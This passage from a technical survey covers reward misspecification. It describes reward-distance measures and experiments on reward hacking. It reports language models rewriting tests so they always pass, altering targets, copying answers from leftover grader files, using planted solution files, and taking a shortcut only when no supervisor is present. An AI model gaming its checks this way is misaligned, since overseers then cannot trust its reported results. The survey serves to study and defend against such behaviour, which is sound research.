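**Normalisation** divides the reward's canonical form by its size, which removes differences in scale. The size can be the Euclidean length or the gap between the highest and lowest returns that any policy earns. If a reward gives every policy the same return, its canonical form is zero, and normalisation leaves it at zero.

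**Measure.** Take the distance between the two normalised functions, for example the Euclidean distance.

In a one-step choice where π picks actions uniformly at random, canonicalising a reward just subtracts its average. The true reward (0, 1, 2) becomes (−1, 0, 1), and the proxy (0, 2, 1) becomes (−1, 1, 0). Both have length √2, so normalising gives (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). Their difference, (0, −0.71, 0.71), has length 1, so the distance between the two rewards is 1. This corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The distance can't exceed 2, because normalised rewards have length 1.

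The table gives the results for four proxies. Losses are shares of the true range, which is 2 points.

| Proxy | Raw distance | STARC distance | Loss from the proxy's favourite action | Loss in the worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 20) | 20.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 25% |
| (0, 2, 1) | 1.4 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2.8 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

An agent that maximises (0, 2, 1) picks action 2 and earns 1 point instead of 2. The worst pair of policies is further apart. Action 3 has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2, while an even mix of actions 1 and 2 also has a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of only 0.5. The proxy is indifferent between them, and a switch from action 3 to the mix loses 1.5 points. (Slightly more weight on action 2 turns the tie into a strict reversal.)

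The proxy (0, 1.5, 2) ranks all three actions correctly, but it overrates action 2 relative to gambles between actions 1 and 3. It gives action 2 the same value as a policy that picks action 3 with probability 3/4 and action 1 otherwise. Under the true reward, that policy is worth 1.5 and action 2 is worth 1.

### Bounds on the worst loss

Let d be the STARC distance between a proxy P and the true reward R, and let "range" be the gap between the best and worst true returns. Consider any two policies π and π′ such that the proxy rates π′ at least as highly as π. Skalse and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss from moving from π to π′:

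J(π, R) − J(π′, R) ≤ U × d × range.

They also prove that, for any P and R, at least one such pair loses at least L × d × range. The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the rewards. For the three proxies in the table with a non-zero distance, the worst loss divided by the distance is between 0.5 and about 0.9.

The upper bound holds because two normalised rewards that are close together give every policy nearly the same return. If their returns differ by at most k for each policy, two policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order can differ by at most 2k in true return. The lower bound relies on return being linear in visit counts. The achievable visit counts contain a small ball, which always has two opposite points with equal proxy return. The difference in true return between these points grows with the angle between the two rewards,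 up to a right angle.

The distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Any other measure with both kinds of bound equals STARC multiplied by a factor that stays between two fixed positive numbers. This result concerns only the worst pair. Under (0, 1.5, 2), for example, full optimisation loses nothing. The theorems also cover only finite environments and do not imply that U is small.

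In large environments, a designer has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. For the exact negative of the true reward, they estimated 1.71 instead of 2. Their estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target and 1.38 for a random reward, so the order was as expected. Such estimates can help a designer choose among candidate proxies, but they are too inaccurate to use in the bound.

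### EPIC, DARD and the argument over dynamics

STARC followed two earlier measures. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, the equivalent-policy invariant comparison, as an alternative to training a policy on a learned reward and watching what it does. With that older method, a training failure can be mistaken for a flaw in the reward. The method can also miss real flaws. If a user prefers A to B to C and the system learns to prefer A to C to B, it still goes to A, so the error doesn't show. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the system goes to C, the user's least favourite.

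EPIC removes shaping by comparing each reward with averages over independently drawn states and actions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

It then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1. In the three-action example, ρ and the distance are both 0.5.

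Gleave and colleagues prove that the true return lost by following a proxy-optimal policy is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures how much more often the optimal policies visit any transition than the chosen distribution does. Sampling transitions uniformly guarantees only that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and 4 actions. With K that large, the bound would be useless unless the distance were tiny.

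Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound measures the loss relative to ‖R‖, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. Suppose two reward functions are opposites on every possible transition but assign the same enormous rewards to impossible ones. These shared rewards dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero, although the best policy under one function is the worst under the other.

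The EPIC distance between two reward functions can also be positive even though they rank policies identically whatever the environment's transition probabilities. For example, suppose both functions give reward only for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and a small positive reward if it moves to a particular second state, and the other swaps these values.

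In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) note that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Training included nothing similar, so the reward's values on these transitions are likely to be arbitrary. Their dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) instead samples next states from a model of the environment. Skalse and colleagues reply that one term of DARD's formula can still involve impossible transitions, and that DARD has no regret bound. They construct a three-state loop in which DARD gives a positive distance between two rewards that are zero on every possible move and differ only on impossible ones.

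This dispute is partly about what a reward distance is for. EPIC is designed to ignore the environment's dynamics so that its bound on regret still holds when the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues concede that EPIC has no lower bound on regret and argue that no distance could have one in arbitrary environments. For instance, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by accounting for the dynamics, and in this example it sets both canonical rewards to zero. However, a small STARC distance in the training environment guarantees nothing in other environments, so the designer has to measure again with the new dynamics.

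In practice the gap between the measures looks modest. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between the measured distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.856 for a Euclidean version of STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

Even a sound distance may not predict the results of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies methods in which a language model writes reward code for simulated robots and revises it after seeing the trained behaviour. On ten manipulation tasks, the rewards from four such methods had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four other control tasks, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. But among the generated rewards, distance barely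 predicted the benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08.

This doesn't contradict EPIC's bound, which concerns optimal policies. The robots had a fixed training budget, and a reward further from the reference can be easier to learn from. The reference can also be wrong. In the same study, scripted humanoids that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned high reference rewards for walking and crawling, so a proxy at distance zero would share the reference's faults.

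### Stopping before the true return falls

A distance covers all policies at once, but training follows a single path through them, and a designer can stop it early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* studies when to stop. It measures disagreement by the angle between the two rewards, counting only directions that policies can move in. This is effectively a version of STARC. Its experiments used small artificial environments and proxies made by blending pairs of random rewards. As optimisation pressure increased, true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. Designers don't choose their proxies at random, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

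In the three-action example, the policy starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3, then follows the steepest increase of the proxy (0, 2, 1). Probability moves from action 1 to action 2 until action 1 has none left, and the true return rises from 1 to 1.33. After that, the proxy return can rise only if probability moves from action 3 to action 2, which lowers the true return back to 1.

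Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the rewards is at most θ. The rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × ‖P‖,

where ‖P‖ is the length of the proxy after projection, or √2 in the example. A slow gain means that the path runs at a wide angle to the proxy. If the gain is slow enough, some reward within θ of the proxy decreases along the path, and the true reward might be that one. Here the gain equals ‖P‖ at first and half of ‖P‖ once action 1 is used up. With θ at 60 degrees, sin θ is 0.87, so the rule stops training at the corner, with a true return of 1.33.

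The rule is pessimistic because it guards against every reward within θ of the proxy. If the true reward were (0, 2, 1.5), about 16 degrees from the proxy, stopping at the corner would give 1.83, while full optimisation would give 2. In the paper's experiments, early stopping prevented every drop but gave up 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A bound that is too small is worse. In the example, any θ below 30 degrees lets training run to the end and incur the whole loss.

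### Penalising drift from a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues, who judge hacking against a reference policy π₀, prove a bound on how far true return can fall below that policy's. The bound depends on r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward under π₀. With returns scaled to averages per step, any policy π that stays within what π₀ sometimes does satisfies

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × ( [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)] / σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²) ).

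Here σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It equals the average ratio of π's visit frequency to π₀'s, minus 1, where the average is taken over the state-action pairs π visits.

In the three-action example, let π₀ choose uniformly at random. Then r is 0.5. A policy that always picks action 2 picks it three times as often as π₀ does, so χ² is 2. The proxy gain and the drift term are both 1.22 standard deviations, so the bound guarantees a true improvement of at least zero. The actual improvement is exactly zero, since both policies have a true return of 1. By Laidlaw and colleagues' standard this is not hacking, although the policy's true return is below the maximum by half of the true range.

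Given the bound, one option is to maximise the proxy return minus a penalty of σ_P√(1 − r²) × √χ². In the example, the policy that maximises this objective picks action 2 about 70 per cent of the time and action 3 otherwise, and its true return is about 1.30.

The usual penalty in chatbot training instead measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. KL divergence penalises very unusual behaviour less severely than χ² does. Comparing action probabilities can also miss drift that builds up over time. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that differed from the reference only by giving slightly less insulin at each step took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

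Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. One proxy left out the political damage from pandemic restrictions, another put the price of insulin ahead of health, and a third rewarded a gardening robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato plant looked watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

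| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

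In every setting, training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking, and training with the χ² penalty beat the reference policy. In the pandemic simulator, though, the penalty recovered only about a ninth of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. For chatbots, each answer is a single step, so the two ways of measuring drift coincide and the penalties differ only in the choice of divergence. Each result uses the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer who cannot measure true reward could not select that way, although the penalty performed well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

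### What a designer has to know

| Method | Needs | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Values of both rewards on any transition, even an impossible one | Comparisons that must survive a change of environment |
| DARD | Values of both rewards and a model of the environment | Learned rewards in a stable physical setting |
| STARC | Values of both rewards and samples from the environment | Benchmarks and simulations with a known true reward |
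| Early stopping | Visit counts and an upper bound on the angle to the true reward | Cases where a drop is unacceptable and lost reward is affordable |
| Drift penalty | A reference policy and an estimate of r | Cases where an acceptable policy already exists |

All three distances require a true reward for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances for offline evaluation when the data include true rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in for the true reward, based on a limited number of expensive queries. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, a proxy's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. They also suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods, since a large group that agrees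 is more likely to be right. That inference is weaker if the models learned from the same judges, because they may share the judges' mistakes.

Early stopping and the drift penalty each need only a single number in place of the whole true reward. For the penalty, experts can estimate r before training on the proxy begins by scoring a sample of the reference policy's behavior. The angle used for early stopping is harder to bound because it depends on every state and action that any policy could reach, including those for which nobody has data.

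## Experiments that optimise a proxy while recording the true objective

Designers can rarely bound the angle between a proxy and the true reward in advance. An experiment avoids this problem because training itself leads the policy to the states that matter. Researchers choose a gold reward to serve as the true reward, train a policy only on the proxy, and score saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, under both rewards. They then look for a point after which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

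Any two checkpoints from that stretch form a counterexample, so optimising the proxy is a way to search for counterexamples. Unlike counterexamples written by hand, these use policies that are known to be reachable.

A gap between the proxy and gold scores is weaker evidence than a fall in the gold score. The rewards may be on different scales, and a slowly rising gold score still means training on the proxy did some good. If the gold score never falls, a reversed pair requires another policy with a lower proxy score and a higher gold score than the trained one.

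### Smooth curves and sudden drops

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt ran an early systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They tested nine proxies in a video game and in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment. They also varied the agents' capability, for example by changing neural network size or training time. Agents hacked the proxy in five of the nine settings. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones, and in some settings the drop in true reward was abrupt. In the traffic simulator, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramps.

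Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found much smoother behaviour in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the gold reward, had it label data, and trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold reward closely followed

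gain = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was

gain = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how much optimising the proxy improves the true objective at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Both changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so measurements on small reward models could help predict the curves of larger ones.

If α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the gold gain under best-of-n peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. But the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so sampling 1,000 answers per prompt gives d of only about 2.4. Reaching the peak would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. A tester who used only best-of-n would therefore see the gold reward rise throughout and miss the decline.

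### Tests that the model can rewrite

When a model trains on code, the proxy is often a set of software tests, and sometimes the model can edit them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment where this is possible. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and a blank for the answer and another with the test, and it may change both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the answer solves the original problem.

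Khalifa and colleagues trained eight openly available language models on the proxy with reinforcement learning. Six of them never learned to cheat and got better at the arithmetic. Someone who tested only those six might have concluded that the proxy was safe. The other two learned to cheat, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, did so in about 60 per cent of its final answers.

The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning for the models that had stayed honest. They fine-tuned them on 15,599 sample answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the tests. About 1.2 per cent of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without any prompting. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96 per cent of its answers. When the researchers removed the cheating samples and repeated the whole procedure, its cheating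 stayed near zero and it solved about 78 per cent of the problems. The proxy was equally hackable in both runs. (Llama 3.1-8B, from another family of models, stayed honest even with the cheating samples.)

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model tries. Suppose a model produces an exploit once in 10,000 answers. A run of 1,000 answers then has about a 10 per cent chance of including it at least once, while a run of 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance. Once the exploit appears and earns full reward, training makes it more common. A few examples in the fine-tuning data can therefore determine whether an experiment reveals a flaw in the proxy.

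The two cheating models that the researchers examined closely also used different loopholes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test so that it always passed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no cheating samples, left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. A designer who knew only about the first loophole and locked the test file would have left the second open.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compared remedies in a version of the same environment. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on samples of which 10 per cent cheated. Reinforcement learning on the tests alone soon led the model to cheat. A KL penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model did not help. The hack rate, the average difference between proxy and gold reward, stayed above 96 per cent at every penalty strength they tried.

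Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty acts on individual tokens (words or parts of words), whereas cheating is a property of the whole answer. From a simple calculation, the penalty also seems to have been too weak. If the fine-tuned model cheats once in 100 answers, a policy that gives only those cheating answers has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from it. At the strongest penalty, 0.01 per unit, that divergence lowers the reward by 0.046 points, while cheating every time raises the proxy reward by about 0.8.

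The researchers' own method cut the hack rate to 1 per cent and raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, close to the result of training on the gold reward. It trains a second model, a discriminator, to tell the sample answers from the policy's answers, and multiplies the test result by the discriminator's estimate of how likely the answer is to be a sample. Cheating started to spread around step 30 of training, then dropped back. The researchers suspect that the discriminator had learned to identify the policy's answers by their cheating. If so, the method depends on sample answers that mostly don't cheat. The researchers don't claim that it will always prevent hacking.

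The gold measure in this experiment is the original test file, run on the model's solution. This measure is sound only if the test has its own copy of the problem. If the test read the target from the file that the model had edited, a model that changed the target would pass the gold test too. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this by checking answers against the original problem.

### A shortcut missing from the search

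Designers can also use the true objective to choose a proxy, by trying many candidates and keeping the one whose agents do best on that objective. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested how well a proxy chosen this way works when the environment changes. The proxies were intrinsic rewards, which help an agent explore by rewarding events such as seeing something new. Each candidate gave the agent four "needs" and rewarded it for relieving them by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing a door. An automated search adjusted the candidates' weights over 1,560 training runs and scored each candidate by how well agents learned two simulated tasks.

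On one of the tasks, which involves finding a key and opening a door, agents trained with the winning reward had an average success rate of 0.84 over the course of training, against 0.29 for agents trained on the task reward alone. On a task that the search had never used, the figures were 0.46 and 0.004.

Metoyer then gave the agents a free action that set all their needs to zero and so collected the whole reward at once. He had calculated from the weights that a reset would be rewarded, and had publicly registered the prediction that learning would collapse, which it did. On the key-and-door task, the average success rate was 0.136 with the action and 0.829 without it, over 20 training runs each. Intrinsic reward per episode was higher with the action, at 0.637 compared with 0.592. The long search and the success on a new task had not revealed the problem, because no environment in either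 contained the shortcut.

The agents were not optimising their reward perfectly. They were also rewarded for finishing the task, and intrinsic reward could not exceed 0.640 in an episode, so an agent that reset its needs once and then finished the task would have earned nearly the maximum reward. Late in training, the agents used the reset on only 8 per cent of steps, less often than if they had chosen at random, and their other actions were also still close to random. The shortcut seems mostly to have stopped the reward from guiding them towards the task. The experiment covers one reward on one task, and Metoyer notes that using the reset carried no penalty.

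### Separating a bad proxy from bad training

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzle environments from 2017, as text for language models. In some of the puzzles, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants. In others, the two rewards are the same, so those puzzles serve as controls.

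In Boat Race, an agent earns observed reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden reward reflects progress around the track. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned through reinforcement learning to step on and off a single arrow. Their observed reward rose to about 22, while their hidden reward ended near 0. A much larger model, told to complete laps but not trained on the puzzle, earned 6.8 observed and 22 hidden. If both ran under the same conditions, they form a reversed pair, in which the behaviour with the higher observed reward has the lower hidden reward.

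Another large model completed laps without being told to. It earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48, and its observed reward was slightly higher than that of the models that cheated. The proxy therefore rewarded the exploit and honest laps about equally, and training settled on the exploit because the exploit came up first and no full lap was tried. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure. Rewarding individual steps more precisely did not fix it, and in a second puzzle, prompting the model to explore delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.

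In that second puzzle, Absent Supervisor, the agent loses observed reward for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. During training, the 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward rose to about 40 and its hidden reward to about 25. The paper rightly points to the remaining gap between them. But the model started near the bottom on both measures, so training on the proxy improved it by the designer's standard, even though it kept using the shortcut.

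Island Navigation is a control, since its observed and hidden rewards are identical. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Each step costs a point and drowning ends the episode, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering about. Because the two rewards match, this failure came entirely from training, but an experimenter who saw only the drownings could easily have blamed the reward.

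The hidden reward can also mislead. In a puzzle about whether an agent lets itself be switched off, one large model scored 41, against an estimated maximum of about 40. Its transcripts showed that it had mistaken the off-switch for an item to collect, and after being shut down it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The score was accurate for that puzzle, but it would poorly predict what the model would do if it recognised the switch.

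### Planted exploits

When a run in any of these experiments finds no problem, the proxy may be sound, or the run may have missed the problem. Testers can find out how often runs miss problems by planting one and counting how many runs expose it.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text games such as Wordle and Battleship. They gave language models access to a simulated file system and hid exploits in it, including a solution file and source code with a bug that lets players break the rules. Because the researchers planted the exploits, a program can record with certainty when a model triggers one, without a human or AI judge. The researchers tested finished models and did not train them further. Twelve models played each game in five runs of three rounds. The table gives the share of runs in which a model used the exploit.

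| Planted exploit | Average over 12 models | Lowest and highest model | Models that never used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% | 3 |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% and 50% | 0 |
| File containing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% | 5 |
| File that changes what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% | 7 |

If each run is treated as a test of the environment, a typical run had an 87 per cent chance of missing the solution file. The choice of model matters a great deal. A tester using any one of seven of the twelve models would have missed the last exploit entirely. A tester who used only o3, an OpenAI model, would have found the solution file in 29 per cent of runs and neither of the exploits aimed at opponents.

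A model may leave an exploit alone because it didn't find it or because it chose not to use it. To help tell these apart, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the Wordle solution was to find, from a file whose location was in the prompt to an encrypted file deep in a maze of folders. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run when they were told where it was, and in none of the runs at any harder level. At the first of those levels, the file was in the starting folder and a single command would have listed it. Restraint therefore doesn't explain why they didn't cheat at the harder levels. One could object that a model may reasonably assume it is allowed to read a file mentioned in its instructions, so the 100 per cent figure may overstate how willing they were to cheat.

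A tester who ran only single, easy games would also miss many cases of exploit use. Models generally used exploits more often as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. In runs of ten consecutive games, some models found the exploit only after several games, and after first using it they almost always used it again.

Countdown-Code provides a similar measure for training. Its exploit was available to all eight models, but direct reinforcement learning found it in only two, so a single run with one of the eight chosen at random would have had a 75% chance of missing it.

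Planted exploits are limited to flaws that someone has thought of. A flaw nobody has thought of may be harder or easier to find than a text file containing the answer, so the miss rate measured on planted exploits can't be assumed to apply to other kinds of flaw. Measuring it is still much better than assuming that a clean run would have caught any problem.

### Stronger optimisers

A designer usually wants to know what will happen under more optimisation than the experiment used. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching log files and speeding up code. The environments contained shortcuts like those common in real evaluations. In one case, o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain records, but it found a file left over from the grading system and copied the answers from it.

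Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's was reinforcement learning. V3 used shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the whole later stage of training differed, not just the reinforcement learning. Other developers' models showed the same pattern, but they differ in even more ways.

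The overall gap is far too large to be chance, but the rates for individual groups of tasks are doubtful. The paper reports that V3's rate was between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent in each of four groups. Each group had ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit among its 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7 per cent, above the reported range. The agreement across the four groups therefore adds little to the overall result.

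Models also used exploits more often on harder tasks. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had exploit rates of zero on the standard tasks, but 1.8 and 1.2 per cent respectively on versions that needed more work and offered the same shortcuts. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Across models, shortcuts also became much more common when a task reached its fifth step, which according to Thaman is the first whose result the agent can't check. When he closed off the shortcuts, for instance by removing access to unneeded files, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent and the success rate barely changed.

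If the gold measure is sound, a fall in gold reward proves that the proxy and the objective diverge somewhere training can reach, and no later experiment can overturn this. If gold reward doesn't fall, that result holds only for the optimiser, starting model, training budget and environment used. Changing the starting model overturned such a result in Countdown-Code, as did adding one action to the environment in Metoyer's experiment.

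Extrapolation could fill some of this gap if gold reward always followed curves like those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. In the earlier illustration, each unit of distance adds less gold reward than the one before (0.9, then 0.7, then 0.5), so a tester could predict the peak well before reaching it. An abrupt transition gives no such warning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began reinforcement learning with almost no cheating and learned to exploit the tests within 100 steps, whereas a curve fitted to its first few steps would have predicted steady progress at arithmetic.

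It therefore makes sense to run the experiment with more optimisation than the designer plans to use, and with several starting models, including one that has already seen examples of cheating. If the gold reward still does not fall, that is useful evidence about weaker optimisers in the same environment, but not about stronger ones. A tester can also search for inputs that the reward model scores wrongly, without training a policy.

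## Adversarial search for counterexamples

Training a policy on a proxy turns up counterexamples as a by-product, but a tester can also look for them directly. Let P be a reward model, and let Q be an independent judge that stands in for the intended objective. The task is to find a prompt x and two answers y and y′ that

maximise P(x, y) − P(x, y′), subject to Q(x, y′) − Q(x, y) ≥ ε.

The judge must rate y worse by at least ε, while the reward model must score it higher by as much as possible. A wide reward margin makes the reversal harder to dismiss as noise and increases the reward a policy gains by producing y.

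In *RubricArmor* (2026), an attacker writes an answer and names a defect in it. If the answer earns full marks under the current rubric (a list of grading criteria), a separate judge decides whether the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. Without the judge, the search would just return the answers the reward model scores highest, and some of those may be good.

Search methods differ in how much use they make of the reward model:

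- Random sampling draws answers from a fixed source and scores them.
- Attribute-based rewriting asks a language model to change an answer in one named respect, such as its politeness, and checks whether the ranking changes.
- Reward-guided generation consults the reward model while writing an answer and steers towards a mistaken score.
- A trained adversary is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to produce answers that get mistaken scores.

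Whether a search finds counterexamples can depend on how it generates them. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that random strings of tokens outscored good reference answers at most 1 per cent of the time on two leading reward models. Gibberish from trained adversaries outscored them 93 to 100 per cent of the time. A tester who tried only random strings would have concluded that these models could recognise gibberish.

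### Steering towards the reward model's mistakes

A successful attack that uses attribute-based rewriting comes with an explanation, but someone has to guess which attributes matter. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) avoids the guessing by using the reward model to guide the search for good answers that the model underrates and bad answers that it overrates.

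The search for an underrated good answer starts with a language model trained to write the kind of answer people prefer. At each step, it takes the model's five most likely next tokens and adds the one that gives the text so far the lowest reward, with an adjustment meant to keep the text fluent. The finished answer should be good, because every token was among the model's five most likely, but its reward should be low. The search for an overrated bad answer uses a language model trained on the same data with the preferences reversed, and picks the tokens with the highest reward.

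In one example, a user asked what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The reward model gave 0.73 to an answer that suggested crushed vitamin capsules and mentioned a possible allergic reaction. It gave −3.56 to a rambling, misspelt refusal produced by the search.

Random changes and attribute-based rewriting both found overrated bad answers but mostly failed to find underrated good ones. Guided search found both kinds but missed some overrated answers. Choosing among ten or more tokens found more of them but made the text less readable, so requiring counterexamples to look natural also limits what the search can find.

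Nobody judges the individual answers before they go into the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang assume that an answer is good or bad according to which language model wrote it, and their filter checks only that the reward model's ranking has flipped. They use Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to judge answers only when evaluating the search. This is risky because a supposedly good answer may score low because it is actually bad, and the filter would then treat a correct score as a mistake. Suppose 5 per cent of the supposedly good answers are bad, and the reward model scores 90 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones low enough to pass the filter. Then about a third of the answers that pass have correct low scores, and retraining would teach the reward model to reverse those scores. The shampoo refusal is a borderline case, since it is harmless but a poor reply to a question about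 a prank.

The researchers generated variants for the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, then trained a new model on the enlarged data. The reported training sets grew by exactly 10 per cent, the increase expected from two variants per selected pair if the filter removed none. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on the other, with 512 test pairs in each.

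Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness by padding test answers, capitalising or misspelling harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. On average, the new model's accuracy fell less than the old one's, although it did slightly worse on capitalisation. The search was not given any of these four changes in advance, so this is some evidence that robustness carries over. But the search had itself found a padded refusal and one with odd capitals, so the test was not far from the training data. The test also used fixed alterations rather than a new guided search against the new model. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that their reward model is universally robust.

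### A hacker and an auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model fixed and train two other models, an Auditor and a Hacker. The Auditor is a small neural network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker is a language model trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly and the Auditor rates as likely to be genuine. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker's language plausible.

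The Auditor learns from examples of both kinds. The genuine examples are answers that people preferred in the reward model's training data, checked against a measure of quality for the task. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the researchers select them by a score:

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then G is 2. C compares the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred answer with the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, both in activation space. In this example, S is 0 if the directions coincide (C is 1) and 2 if they are at right angles (C is 0). An S of 2 marks the Hacker's answer as a likely exploit.

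So whether an answer counts as an exploit depends on a formula applied to the reward model's own scores and activations. An answer that improved on the preferred one in some unfamiliar way could also get a high S and be wrongly labeled an exploit. Beigi and colleagues tested for this by choosing the exploits with task-specific measures instead. The resulting Auditor had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.82 with the formula. (AUC is the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, and guessing gives 0.5.) In these tasks, at least, the formula seems to work about as well as a direct check.

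The researchers then trained ordinary policies on the reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate. This estimate averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With a power of 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4 per cent. A mild false alarm therefore removes only part of an answer's reward.

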